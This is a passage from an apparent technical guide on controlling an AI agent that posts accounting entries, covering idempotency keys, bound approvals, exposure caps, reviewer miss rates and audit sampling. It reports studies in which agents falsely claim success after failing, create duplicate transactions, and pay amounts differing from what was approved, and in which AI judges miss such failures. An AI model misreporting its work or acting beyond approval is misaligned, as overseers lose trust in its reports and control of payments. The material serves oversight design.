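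For the accrual, let A be "delivered by 31 March" and B be "no invoice posted". Suppose the company has 1,430 deliveries on record up to that date:

| Interface | No invoice | Invoice posted | Sum | All deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 130 | 1,300 | 1,430 | 1,430 |
| Ignores the invoice filter | 1,430 | 1,430 | 2,860 | 1,430 |
| Reports at most 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Skips 5 deliveries with a blank invoice field | 125 | 1,300 | 1,425 | 1,430 |

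The identity fails in the last three rows. In the fourth row, the interface may be working as designed, since a blank field can match neither filter, but the failed check still helps a reviewer find five deliveries that the accrual would have omitted.

Some ledgers can't express "not B" directly. Intuit's query language has no OR, and its list of operators has no NOT. The harness can use the opposite comparison instead, as in these three counts of customer invoices:

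```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Invoice WHERE TxnDate <= '2026-03-31'
    AND TxnDate >= '2026-03-01'

SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Invoice WHERE TxnDate <= '2026-03-31'
    AND TxnDate < '2026-03-01'

SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Invoice WHERE TxnDate <= '2026-03-31'
```

The first two query results should add up to the third. If a colleague posts an invoice between the queries, this test can fail even when there is no error, so the harness should repeat a failed test once or count only records created before a fixed time.

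As with counts, the value of deliveries with an invoice plus the value of those without should equal the value of all deliveries. A harness that holds the records can check this itself. It can also test each record against the filter, which catches a fault that the count check misses. If a search for supplier 12 also returns suppliers 120 and 121, the matching and non-matching counts still add up to the total, but the supplier numbers on the extra records don't match the filter.

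### Clean failures and silent failures

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into three outcomes: success; clean failure, in which the action has no effect and the agent learns that it failed; and silent failure, in which the action takes effect in the wrong place without an error. Checks before an action are also useful because refusing a valid action only makes the agent retry, whereas a silent failure corrupts whatever comes after it.

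To measure silent failures, Althoubi fixed the correct result of each action before running it. One experiment used 640 edits to program files, some specified by line number and others by quoting the text to replace. After the file had shifted by one line, edits by line number silently damaged 99.1% of files. Edits that required an exact match with the quoted text never failed silently in the main tests, but only 17.6% of them succeeded when the file had changed. A more flexible tool, which rejected unclear matches, made one silent error in 8,320 trials. It applied about half of the edits to changed files, compared with 98% for a tool that accepted less certain matches.

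Account numbers have the same weakness as line numbers. Account 6100 in the previous section, for example, changed from repairs to travel. If the agent has to submit "6100, repairs" and the harness compares both parts with the current list of accounts, the harness will reject the entry instead of posting it to travel. For suppliers, the harness can require a number, a name and a tax number, and check that they belong together.

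Althoubi's other experiment covered 9,930 computer commands. The full set of checks caught 95.8% of the invalid ones but also rejected 10% of the valid ones. Two exact checks, for syntax and for whether the program exists, caught half of the errors and rejected no valid command. A ledger harness can likewise block an entry that breaks an exact rule, such as a ban on posting to a closed period, and only warn a reviewer when an entry breaks a rule that is a guess, such as a limit on what is usual for that supplier.

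The errors in both experiments were artificial, and Althoubi tried only 51 actions from a real model, all of them valid. The paper mentions having software check a database write before making it permanent only as a possible extension. The checks also do not assess whether an action was a good idea, so an entry to the wrong account would pass if the account's name and number matched.

### Posting once when the connection fails

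If the harness sends the accrual and receives no answer, the request may have been lost, the ledger may have posted the entry but its reply was lost, or the request may still be waiting in a queue. According to Apideck's *QuickBooks Desktop*, an update can time out after 28 seconds even though QuickBooks still applies it when a connecting program next runs. The vendor tells developers to read the record back before they retry.

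Reading back the ledger can confirm that an entry has posted, but it can't distinguish a request that is still waiting from one that was lost. *RetryBench* (2026) makes the same point about tool calls in general. If the harness finds nothing and sends the accrual again, both requests may go through, and the company records $1.3 million instead of $650,000.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how often agents create duplicates after a fault. Li injected faults into requests that nine recent models sent to simulated services such as billing, email and databases. When the service had acted and only the reply was lost, the six frontier models created a duplicate in 0.5% of cases, because they checked before retrying. Their duplicate rate was 56% when the request was still on its way and 74% when the network itself delivered the request twice. In 90% of the runs that produced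 a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. The study does not show how often such faults occur.

An idempotency key is a unique label that makes a repeated request take effect only once. The harness creates one key for the March accrual, saves it and sends it with every attempt. The ledger posts the first request with that key and returns the original result for any later request with the same key and content.

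The ledger has to save the key and the entry together. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a design that saves both in one database transaction, so either both exist or neither does. If the same key arrives with different content, the database rejects it. In the previous section's example, where an agent debits repairs on the first attempt and machinery on the second, the database would reject the second attempt.

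When every service in Li's test accepted keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% with no other change. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it later, in one case by adding "retry1" to the end. Agents that reused the original key after a delayed request created no duplicates in 432 retries. The harness should therefore create and attach the key itself.

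Waiting before a retry is a poor substitute for keys unless the longest possible delay is short and known. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, a policy that waited an hour completed 84% of tasks exactly once and took 50 minutes on average. Keys attached by software achieved 94% in a minute and a half. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor and Phadke, 2026) reports that a wrapper that uses keys and checks results before retrying also reduced duplicates. In Li's data, a similar wrapper produced duplicates in 68% of cases with delayed requests when most services did not accept keys, which suggests that keys matter most when requests are delayed.

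Keys also have practical gaps. Services eventually delete them, and *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) argues that the longest delay between two attempts must be shorter than the time a key is kept. If a ledger keeps keys for 24 hours and a failed job restarts after a weekend, the ledger treats the retry as a new request. A service can also require keys on only some routes. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that the payment protocol ACP requires a key for purchases through its ordinary web interface, but not through its version for MCP, the standard many agents use.

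If the ledger does not accept keys but enforces unique references, the harness can put a key in the entry's reference field. If the ledger does neither, the harness should hold the entry after a timeout until a person has found out whether it was posted.

### Approval of an exact payment

An approval gives little protection if the transaction can change afterwards. In nine Bank-World tasks that required approval, the four models carried out the action in 255 attempts, 31 of them without approval and another 10 with an amount that differed from the approved one. In one case, Gemini 4 Argon transferred $51,800 when the approved amount was $43,650, even though it had seen that a revised request was still pending. Grok 4.7 made no such error in 67 attempts, but a company should not have to rely on its choice of model. The simulated bank recorded the approvals, but its software did not block transfers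 that lacked approval or differed from the approved amount.

To block payments that change after approval, the harness can bind each approval to its transaction. Ordinary code turns all the payment's fields into a short fingerprint, called a digest, which changes if any field changes. The approver sees the fields and approves that digest. Just before payment, the code recalculates the digest and pays only if it matches the approved one. *Provable Authority* (2026) sets out such a protocol and adds that the approver must have authority over that transaction.

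An approval should specify the amount, the payee and the bank account. PYMNTS describes finance chiefs who now tie approval to all three. If the approval doesn't cover the account number, someone could change it afterward and the agent could pay "the repair company" at the wrong account.

Under the European payment rules in *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the code a payer uses to confirm a payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates the code. For a batch of payments, the code need only cover the total and the list of payees, so it could miss an error that Rupawalla observed. In 15 of 32 attempts to divide $40,000 among three business partners, the total and the recipients were right, but one partner received $165 too much and the other two too little. A company that approves payments in batches should tie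 the approval to the payee and amount on each line.

A bound approval also needs someone other than the agent to give it. The usual rule, which accountants call segregation of duties, is that no one person or program may request, approve and carry out the same payment. For an agent this comes down to access rights:

- The agent can prepare a payment, but it cannot create approvals or change a supplier's bank details.
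- The approver works in a separate system that shows the payment's actual fields instead of the agent's summary.
- The payment program accepts only payments with a valid approval, and the agent cannot change that program.

Dividing the work between three agents adds no protection if all three use the same login. An approval tied to a specific payment does not show that the payment was correct, because the approver may not have checked it carefully.

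### A cap on exposure

A company can't ask a person to approve all 10,000 entries each month. For those that the agent posts alone, it can limit the damage with a cap on their total value. Let V be the most that the agent may post per day, and let D be the number of working days until an independent check has covered an entry and someone has corrected what it found. At any moment, the unchecked entries are at most those of the last D days. If no entry can overstate an account by more than its own amount, then

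largest undetected overstatement = V × D

To stay within a materiality threshold M, the company needs V ≤ M ÷ D. For the illustrative company, with M = $500,000 and 20 working days in the month:

| Working days until checked and corrected | Highest daily cap |
|---|---|
| 20 | $25,000 |
| 5 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $250,000 |
| 1 | $500,000 |

In the first section's example, 9,900 of the month's entries are for $1,000 each and the other 100 are for $401,000 each. The small entries total $495,000 a day. With a check every evening, the agent could post all of them without approval, and people would approve about five large entries a day. If the check takes until the following evening, the cap falls to $250,000 and about half of the small entries need approval too. Faster checking therefore lets the agent post more without approval than a better model would, because the cap does not depend on the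 error rate.

The cap on unchecked entries is set as if all of them could be wrong, because a single fault, such as reading every amount in the wrong currency, can make all of an agent's entries wrong at once. An average error rate based on past months would not account for such a fault. At a rate of 2%, the expected errors in $500,000 of unchecked entries would be about $10,000, even though the full $500,000 could be wrong.

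The formula must also account for the kinds of errors that can occur. Swapping debit and credit leaves an account wrong by twice the amount, so the cap must be half as high unless the harness fixes which side each type of entry uses. The harness should add up the absolute amounts of entries, or an agent could post $300,000 of wrong debits and $300,000 of wrong credits and appear to have used none of its allowance. It should also apply the $1,000 approval limit to each whole invoice, or an agent could split a $6,000 invoice into six entries that need no approval.

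Independent checks miss errors as well. Suppose the company checks every five days with a daily cap of $100,000, and each check misses 10% of errors by value. Just before the fourth check, the ledger could contain $500,000 of unchecked errors and $150,000 that the first three checks missed. To keep the total at $500,000, the company would have to lower the cap to about $76,900 a day.

As the first section explained, a cap on value does not limit understatement. If there is a purchase order, the harness can partly address this by counting the larger of the order amount and the entry amount towards the cap.

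### What a reversal can undo

While a period is open, the company can correct a wrong entry by posting an opposite one, before anyone outside the company relies on the wrong balances. The ledger keeps both entries, so an auditor can see what happened. After the period is locked, the company usually posts the correction in the current month. If it recorded a $5,000 repair twice in March and corrects this in May, the balance sheet is right from May onwards, but March's profit stays $5,000 too low and May's is $5,000 too high.

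Published accounts are harder to correct. If the error was material, the company generally has to issue corrected figures, but these cannot undo a loan that a bank has already made based on the old ones.

Correcting the ledger does not bring back money that has left the company. On ACH, the main US network for transfers between bank accounts, a company can reverse a payment only for specific errors, according to *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024) from Nacha, which writes the network's rules. Nacha explains elsewhere that these errors include duplicates, wrong recipients and wrong amounts. The reversal must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days of settlement, and that bank has no obligation to process it.

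The receiving bank may also return the reversal because the account no longer holds enough money. The Clearing House (2021) describes a company that mistakenly sent duplicate payments and had its reversal returned for this reason. The company could try again, but only within the same five days. After that, the company's bank can still ask for the money back. Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* states that the bank may make this request for any reason, and that the receiving bank has to answer within ten banking days but may refuse.

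These deadlines affect how often a company should check. A weekly check could find a duplicate payment on the fifth banking day after settlement, with only hours left to reverse it. It is safer to post the invoice at once and hold the payment until it has been independently checked. There is plenty of time for this check if the supplier allows 30 days to pay, but much less if the company wants a discount for paying within ten days.

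## Review by people and other AI models, and how to measure what it misses

A harness can only block entries that break a rule. A reviewer, either an accountant or a second AI model, has to catch errors that break no rule, such as a repair recorded as machinery. Both kinds of reviewer miss some errors, and how many depends heavily on what they look at.

### What a reviewer has to look at

Suppose the agent records a $5,000 repair as an asset by debiting machinery, and explains that the work extended the machine's life. The explanation fits the entry because the same model wrote both after misreading the invoice. An accountant who reads only the entry and the explanation will probably approve the posting, but could catch the error by opening the invoice, which shows that the supplier replaced a worn drive belt. That repair keeps the machine running as before, so its cost is an expense.

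A stricter method is for the accountant to re-derive the entry from the invoice before looking at the agent's version. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people rely less on wrong AI advice if they have to decide before they see it. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they help when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task. An agent that cites "page 2, line 4: replace drive belt" is therefore more useful to a reviewer than one that writes a paragraph of reasoning.

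Different errors need different evidence:

| Error | What the reviewer has to look at |
|---|---|
| Wrong amount | The invoice |
| Wrong account | The invoice's description of the work, and the company's policy on what counts as an asset |
| Wrong period | The date of the delivery or the work |
| Wrong entity | The order, or the site where the work took place |
| Duplicate | Earlier entries for the same supplier |
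| Omission | A list of invoices or deliveries that did not come from the agent |
| Right amount, wrong evidence | The order or delivery record for that event |

A reviewer who goes through the agent's entries one by one will never find a transaction the agent failed to post. Re-deriving every entry also takes a lot of labor. At three minutes each, 10,000 entries a month take 500 hours, which is about three full-time jobs.

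*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) measured how an AI reviewer's ability to catch errors depends on how much evidence it checks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs, each with nine figures from three companies' accounts. Some briefs contained one planted error. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. It caught 32% of the planted errors when limited to one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every figure.

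In a second experiment, the reviewer chose how much to look up. All 20 reviews that opened a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it. The 16 errors that got through were all in briefs where the reviewer opened no such line. The task was easy in one respect, because a figure either matches the accounts or doesn't. A reviewer who has to decide whether an invoice belongs under repairs or machinery can read the right invoice and still choose the wrong account.

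### How the expected error rate affects checking

In the second experiment, Lijo also told the reviewer how often the drafts were wrong. The true rate was 30%, and each version covered the same 40 drafts:

| What the reviewer was told | Reviews with no lookup | Briefs that still had a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of drafts are wrong | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| 3% of drafts are wrong | 29 of 40 | 22.5% |

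In a third version, the reviewer was told 3% and instructed to treat that figure as unverified. Wrong figures still reached 17.5% of the briefs. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the model noted that the 3% was unverified but checked nothing.

The reviewer's instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and an undetected error as 10 hours, so a full check of 27 minutes saved time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. The reviewer did the arithmetic correctly but skipped the check because it had the wrong error rate. This was a small experiment by one author that tested one model and no people. Still, it gives a company a reason not to put a vendor's accuracy claim in a reviewer's instructions.

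Lijo's model of checking also implies that the miss rate can rise when the agent improves. Suppose a share q of drafts contain an error, and the chance that a reviewer has still not found it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error. Correcting an error costs R minutes if the reviewer finds it and c minutes if it gets through. The expected cost per draft is then

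V + q(1 − e^(−V/κ))R + qe^(−V/κ)c

Setting the derivative with respect to V to zero gives

qe^(−V/κ) = κ ÷ (c − R)

The left side is the share of drafts that still contain an error when the reviewer stops. The right side does not depend on q. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, it is about 0.85%, or 85 silent errors in 10,000 entries. If the agent gets 10% of entries wrong, the miss rate is 8.5%. If a better agent gets 2% wrong, the reviewer spends less time on each entry and still lets 85 errors through, so the miss rate rises to 42%.

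The formula assumes a reviewer who knows the error rate and adjusts effort smoothly. But when Lijo's AI reviewer knew the true rate, it checked either everything or nothing in 96% of cases. Whatever the exact pattern, a miss rate measured before an agent is upgraded may be too low afterward, so a company should measure it again.

### How much people over-rely on AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. In accounting software, correcting an entry often takes several minutes, while approving it takes one click.

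Estimates of the size of the effect vary. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, then switched to wrong advice at rates of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. The experiment did not test whether people overlook a problem that the AI has failed to flag, which is the greater danger for a finance team that reads only the 10 exceptions its software picks out of 3,000 rows.

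There is also evidence that professionals are less prone to over-relying on AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found over-reliance and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. Studies that gave experts their real work found much less over-reliance or none.

AI can still mislead experts, though. Lijo cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. The share who got the right answer was 84.5% without AI, 70.6% with GPT-4, and 60.0% with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it. The consultants with AI also finished sooner. Accountants know their work and are accountable for it, so they may resist wrong suggestions better than online workers do, but a company has to measure its own reviewers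 to find out.

### Agents that report success after failing

A reviewer may take an agent's report that a task is done as evidence that it is. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied how often such reports are false. One data set contained 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families. A program compared the final database state with the correct one, so Advani could identify runs in which the agent claimed success but had failed.

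These false successes made up 45 to 48% of failures in the airline and retail domains, but 3% in the telecom domain, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Advani also analysed agents that wrote programs to use everyday apps such as email and payments. After excluding agents that always reported success and runs that ended without a report, Advani found that false successes made up 75.8% of 1,879 failures.

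These are shares of failures, not of all runs. The customer-service data contained 616 false successes, about 6% of all runs. Rates ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning often contained an argument that an action must have worked instead of a check that it had.

Advani then asked five models to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and scored the judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge exceeded 0.65 on the customer-service runs, even with the full task specification and the list of expected actions. The judges treated confident closing messages as evidence of success.

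Much simpler programs did better. They learned from labelled examples which words and word pairs were typical of false successes, and reached an AUROC of 0.83 on customer-service tasks that were not in the training data. If a company reviewed the 10% of runs that such a detector scored as most suspicious, it would find 72% of the false successes, though half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. With the best AI judge, it would find 13%.

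On the app tasks, detectors that used the sequence of actions reached 0.95, while the judges did no better than 0.54. But these figures measure how well each method separated false claims of success from failures the agent admitted, because the filtered data contained no real successes. A company can already see the failures its agent admits, so it needs a method that separates false claims of success from true ones, which these figures do not measure.

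The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also old models now. They read records of what the agents had done but could not query the database. AI judges can do well when they are given the right answer. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and had it grade financial spreadsheets built by agents. It agreed with experts on 92% of 408 judgments. Reviewers of a ledger have no reference solution unless someone re-derives the entry.

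Advani's results support checking what an agent did instead of trusting its report, which for a ledger means reading each entry back. However, this doesn't catch most silent errors. If an agent wrongly debits the machinery account for a repair, it will truthfully report that debit, and the entry will match the report.

The percentages don't carry over to bookkeeping, because customer-service tasks are too different. The low telecom figure is consistent with the idea that having a second party who can see the result reduces false successes, as a bank or supplier can for a ledger. But the figure comes from one domain with 15 false successes, and telecom tasks may differ in other ways.

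A company would also have to train its own detector. When Advani trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, AUROC fell to 0.69 or lower. Adding 100 false successes and 100 admitted failures from the new domain raised the simplest detector's AUROC to 0.83. The illustrative company has about 20 silent errors a month, so collecting 100 would take about five months, even if it found every one.

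### Failures that people noticed

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks, most of which showed no problem during the failures. People who read the assistant's output noticed about 70% of the failures.

The 70% partly reflects how Wu chose the cases, because faults that a test caught at once did not count as silent failures. Wu also warns that the operator was unusually attentive and that the count omits failures nobody has noticed yet. The study is good evidence that people can notice faults that thousands of tests miss, but the 70% comes from a single system.

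Some of its failures were also easier to spot than a wrong journal entry. In one, the model received an error message instead of news and wrote an analysis of a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face that had never happened. Readers are more likely to doubt such a story than a repairs total of $35,000 that should be $40,000.

The longest failure lasted 60 days. A backup did not run because the program lacked permission to read a disk. The diagnostic tools lacked the same permission, so they returned empty results, which looked normal. A reconciliation program would fail in the same way if it could not read the bank's data and listed no exceptions. It should report how many records it compared, so a reviewer can tell "no differences" from "no data".

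### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

If one reviewer misses 20% of errors, adding a second seems to reduce the share to 4% (0.2 × 0.2). That is correct only if their misses are independent. To see what happens otherwise, let X₁ be 1 if the first reviewer misses a given error and 0 if not, and define X₂ in the same way for the second. If each misses a share p of errors, each variable has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The correlation between them is

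ρ = (P(both miss) − p²) ÷ (p(1 − p))

and rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each reviewer misses p = 20% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss the same 12% of errors. Of the illustrative company's 200 wrong entries a month, one reviewer would miss 40. Adding a second reviewer would reduce this to 8 if their misses were independent, but only to 24 if the correlation were 0.5.

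Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never talk to each other, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose 160 of the 200 errors are easy and each reviewer misses 5% of them. The other 40 are hard and each reviewer misses 80% of them. Each reviewer then misses 8 easy and 32 hard errors, or 20% of the total. Even if chance alone decides which errors each reviewer misses within a group, both will miss the same 0.4 easy errors and 25.6 hard ones on average. That is 13% of the total, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56.

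AI models show correlations of this size in other fields. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula gives nearly the same ratio, 7.4, since with p = 8% both models miss 4.8% of cases instead of 0.64%.

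Larger panels don't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. With *k* judges and an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is about

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. People disagree about many of these items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible answers.

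Studies disagree on how much a company gains by choosing a reviewer model from another provider. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantially higher error correlations between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between same-provider and cross-provider pairs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and another kind of AI judge.

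A weaker model can make a better second reviewer than a strong one if it makes different mistakes. When the two miss rates differ, the formula becomes

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In Hossain and colleagues' data, small open-weight models were wrong about 34% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the strongest models. If one of these small models were paired with a strong model that has an 8% error rate, both would be wrong on about 3.6% of items, compared with 4.8% for two strong models. But the small model would also raise false alarms on about 30% of all items by disagreeing with correct answers from the strong model.

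Models are also more useful for raising flags than for voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so if a person had reviewed every question on which the models disagreed, at most 1.6% of the answers could have been wrong without being flagged. A company that tries this with journal entries would have to find out how many disagreements its staff can review.

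The surest way to make reviewers less likely to miss the same errors is to give them different evidence, such as the invoice for one and the supplier's statement for the other. Having another copy of the agent review the work helps less. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports 170 software repairs that passed their tests but left or created security flaws, which AI reviewers had not stopped. All the agents in that study used one small, older model. The study also counted only flaws that survived, so it does not show what share the reviewers caught.

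### Measuring the miss rate with seeded errors

A company can test its reviewers by planting errors among the real entries in the review queue and counting how many they catch. The harness prevents these seeded errors from posting.

Suppose the company plants 60 errors and the reviewers catch all 60. Their miss rate could still be above zero. With a miss rate of m, the chance of catching all 60 is (1 − m)⁶⁰. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of m for which this chance falls to 5%:

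m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

If they miss one of the 60, the bound rises to 7.7%, and if they miss three, to 12.4%.

These bounds apply to real errors only if the seeded errors resemble them. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) changed single figures in the accounts of 43 large companies and asked models whether the accounts were consistent. One model caught all 62 seeded errors with no false alarms. But many of the changed figures had decimals, such as $534.66 million, in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded them as a real company would, the same model caught 79%. A company relying on the first test would have calculated an upper bound of 4.7% for a miss rate that was really about 21%.

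Errors that staff caught in the past are also poor ones to plant, because they are the ones that reviewers can catch. A better method is for the company to run the agent on old documents for which accountants have re-derived the correct entries, and plant the entries it gets wrong. The company should also plant errors that came to light late, for example through a supplier's complaint. To test for omissions, it can add an invoice to the records without an entry.

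The miss rate also depends on the mix of errors. Suppose half of the 60 seeded errors are wrong amounts and half are wrong accounts. Reviewers catch all 30 wrong amounts but only 24 of the 30 wrong accounts, so they miss 10% of the seeded errors overall and 20% of the wrong accounts. If nine in ten of the agent's real errors are wrong accounts, the expected miss rate on real errors is 18% (0.9 × 20%).

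A test in which each planted error appears alone can overstate how many errors a reviewer catches. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), AI auditors searched records of trades for a planted violation. When the records also contained a second genuine defect, one model's detection rate for the violation fell from 93% to 30% and another's from 78% to 32%. The models had been told that exactly one record was wrong, so they may have stopped after finding one. A human reviewer who sends an entry back for a wrong date may likewise not check the account.

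Seeds should also be rare. If reviewers notice that a tenth of the queue is wrong, they will check harder than usual, as Lijo's AI reviewer did when it expected more errors. Sixty seeds spread over the example company's 10,000 entries raise the share of wrong entries only from 2% to about 2.6%.

A reviewer who flags everything has a miss rate of zero, so the company has to count false alarms too. In Panda's test, nine of 14 models flagged 95 to 100% of the correct accounts when they worked from a checklist. *AuditCopilot* (2025) planted 50 anomalies among 5,000 entries in a synthetic ledger. A standard program, which scores each entry by how unusual it is, caught all 50 and raised 169 false alarms. A small language model caught 49 and raised 685. At three minutes per false alarm, a person would need about 8 hours to check the program's and 34 to check the language model's. Both tools would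 probably do worse on an error that the agent repeats every month.

Seeded errors can test software checks as well as reviewers. Wu's system had 67 checks that had run no code for months but reported success every time. Wu found them by deliberately creating a fault that a new check should have caught and seeing the check pass. If a company plants seeded errors before its automated checks rather than after them, it measures the combined miss rate of all its controls, which it needs to calculate silent errors.

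### Estimating unseen errors from two lists

Capture-recapture can estimate how many errors reviewers miss, without anyone planting errors. Biologists use it to count animals. They mark some, release them, and see what share of a later catch is marked. A company can have two reviewers check the same entries separately and compare their lists of errors.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 24 of the second's 30 errors, or 80%. If the first reviewer also found 80% of all errors, the total is 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. Together the two found 46 different errors (40 + 30 − 24), so about 4 remain unseen. The general formula is

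total errors ≈ (first list × second list) ÷ errors on both lists

Because the numbers are so small, the estimate of 50 has a standard error of about 3 from chance alone. Someone also has to remove the false alarms from both lists before calculating the estimate, because a false alarm that only one reviewer raised would inflate it.

The larger problem is that reviewers tend to miss the same errors. The method assumes that the first reviewer is no more likely to find an error the second found than any other error. In the earlier example of 160 easy and 40 hard errors, each reviewer finds 160 of the 200 on average, and about 146 are on both lists. The formula gives 160 × 160 ÷ 146, or about 175 errors in total. The two reviewers have found 174 between them, so the estimated number missed is about one, when the actual number is 26.

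Errors that are hard for one reviewer to find are usually hard for the other, so the company should treat the estimate of unseen errors as a minimum. But if one reviewer concentrates on amounts and the other on accounts, their lists overlap less and the estimate is too high. The company can partly check the estimate against errors discovered later. If suppliers and auditors report ten errors that neither reviewer found, an estimate of four unseen errors was too low.

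### Combining bounds on the error rate and the miss rate

A company can calculate an upper limit on its undetected errors by multiplying its number of entries by upper bounds for the error rate and the miss rate, but each bound has a chance of being too low. If each is calculated at 95% confidence, each can fail 5% of the time, so the chance that both hold could be as low as 90%. To keep 95% confidence in the product, the company has to split the allowed 5% between the two bounds, for example by calculating each at 97.5%. This works even if the two failures are related, because the chance that at least one bound fails is never more than the sum of their separate chances of failing.

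Suppose the illustrative company's accountants re-derive 400 of the agent's entries, chosen at random before review, and find 8 wrong. Its reviewers also catch all 60 seeded errors. The results are:

| | Measured | Upper bound at 95% | Upper bound at 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| Miss rate | 0% | 4.9% | 6.0% |
| Silent errors in 10,000 entries | 0 | 17 | 23 |

The company can state with 95% confidence that it should expect no more than about 23 silent errors a month. The 17 in the middle column holds only with 90% confidence. The company can also split the 5% risk unevenly between the error rate and the miss rate, provided it chooses the split before seeing the results. Allowing 1% for the error rate and 4% for the miss rate lowers the limit only slightly, to about 22.

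Seeding more errors can lower the bound further. To lower it from 23 to 10 with the same error-rate test, the reviewers would have to catch all of 143 seeded errors instead of all of 60.

The 23 is a bound on the monthly average, so a single month could have 30 by chance. It also depends on the seeded errors being realistic, which no calculation can confirm. If reviewers miss 21% of real errors, the rounded miss rate of the model in Panda's test, 200 wrong entries would leave 42 silent errors. A random sample of posted entries doesn't depend on the seeds, because it directly measures the errors that remain in the ledger.

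## Sampling posted entries to bound the remaining error

After the month's other controls have run, the company can draw posted entries at random and have an accountant re-derive each one from its source documents. Any mistake the accountant finds is a silent error, because it has already passed the harness, the reviewers and the reconciliations. The result depends on the draw being random and the accountant's checks being correct, regardless of how accurate the agent is.

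The company has to draw the sample after all other controls have run, since an earlier sample would include errors that a later control was about to catch. It should also lock the period before the draw and have ordinary code select the entries, so that neither the agent nor its reviewers know in advance which entries someone will re-derive.

### The bound from a clean sample

The calculation is the one that bounded the miss rate for seeded errors. If n random entries are all right, the upper bound at 95% confidence is the error rate p at which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 5%:

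p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large samples the result is close to 3 ÷ n. At three minutes per entry, it gives:

| Entries checked, all right | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors in 10,000 entries | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 487 | 3 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 | 50 |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 10 | 150 |

The 60-entry row matches an example in the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling. If an auditor can tolerate a 5% rate of deviations from a control and finds none in 60 items, the auditor may treat the risk of a higher true rate as acceptably low. The auditor may judge that risk too high if the sample contains two or more deviations. The exact upper bound for two deviations is about 10%.

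The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the ledger. A ledger of a million entries would also need a sample of about 300 clean entries for a 1% bound. The formula becomes too cautious only when the sample is a large part of the ledger, as in the last row. There, about 2,400 clean entries, drawn without repeats, are enough to show that at most 10 of 10,000 are wrong.

A clean sample of 300 entries gives a limit of 99 silent errors. This is weaker than the limit of 23 that the company calculated earlier with seeded errors, but it does not depend on how realistic the seeded errors were. The limit can be far above the true number. If the ledger contains 20 silent errors, a sample of 300 will be clean about 55% of the time, and the company will be able to claim only that there are no more than 99. One wrong entry in the sample raises the limit to 157, and two raise it to 208.

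### Sampling dollars instead of entries

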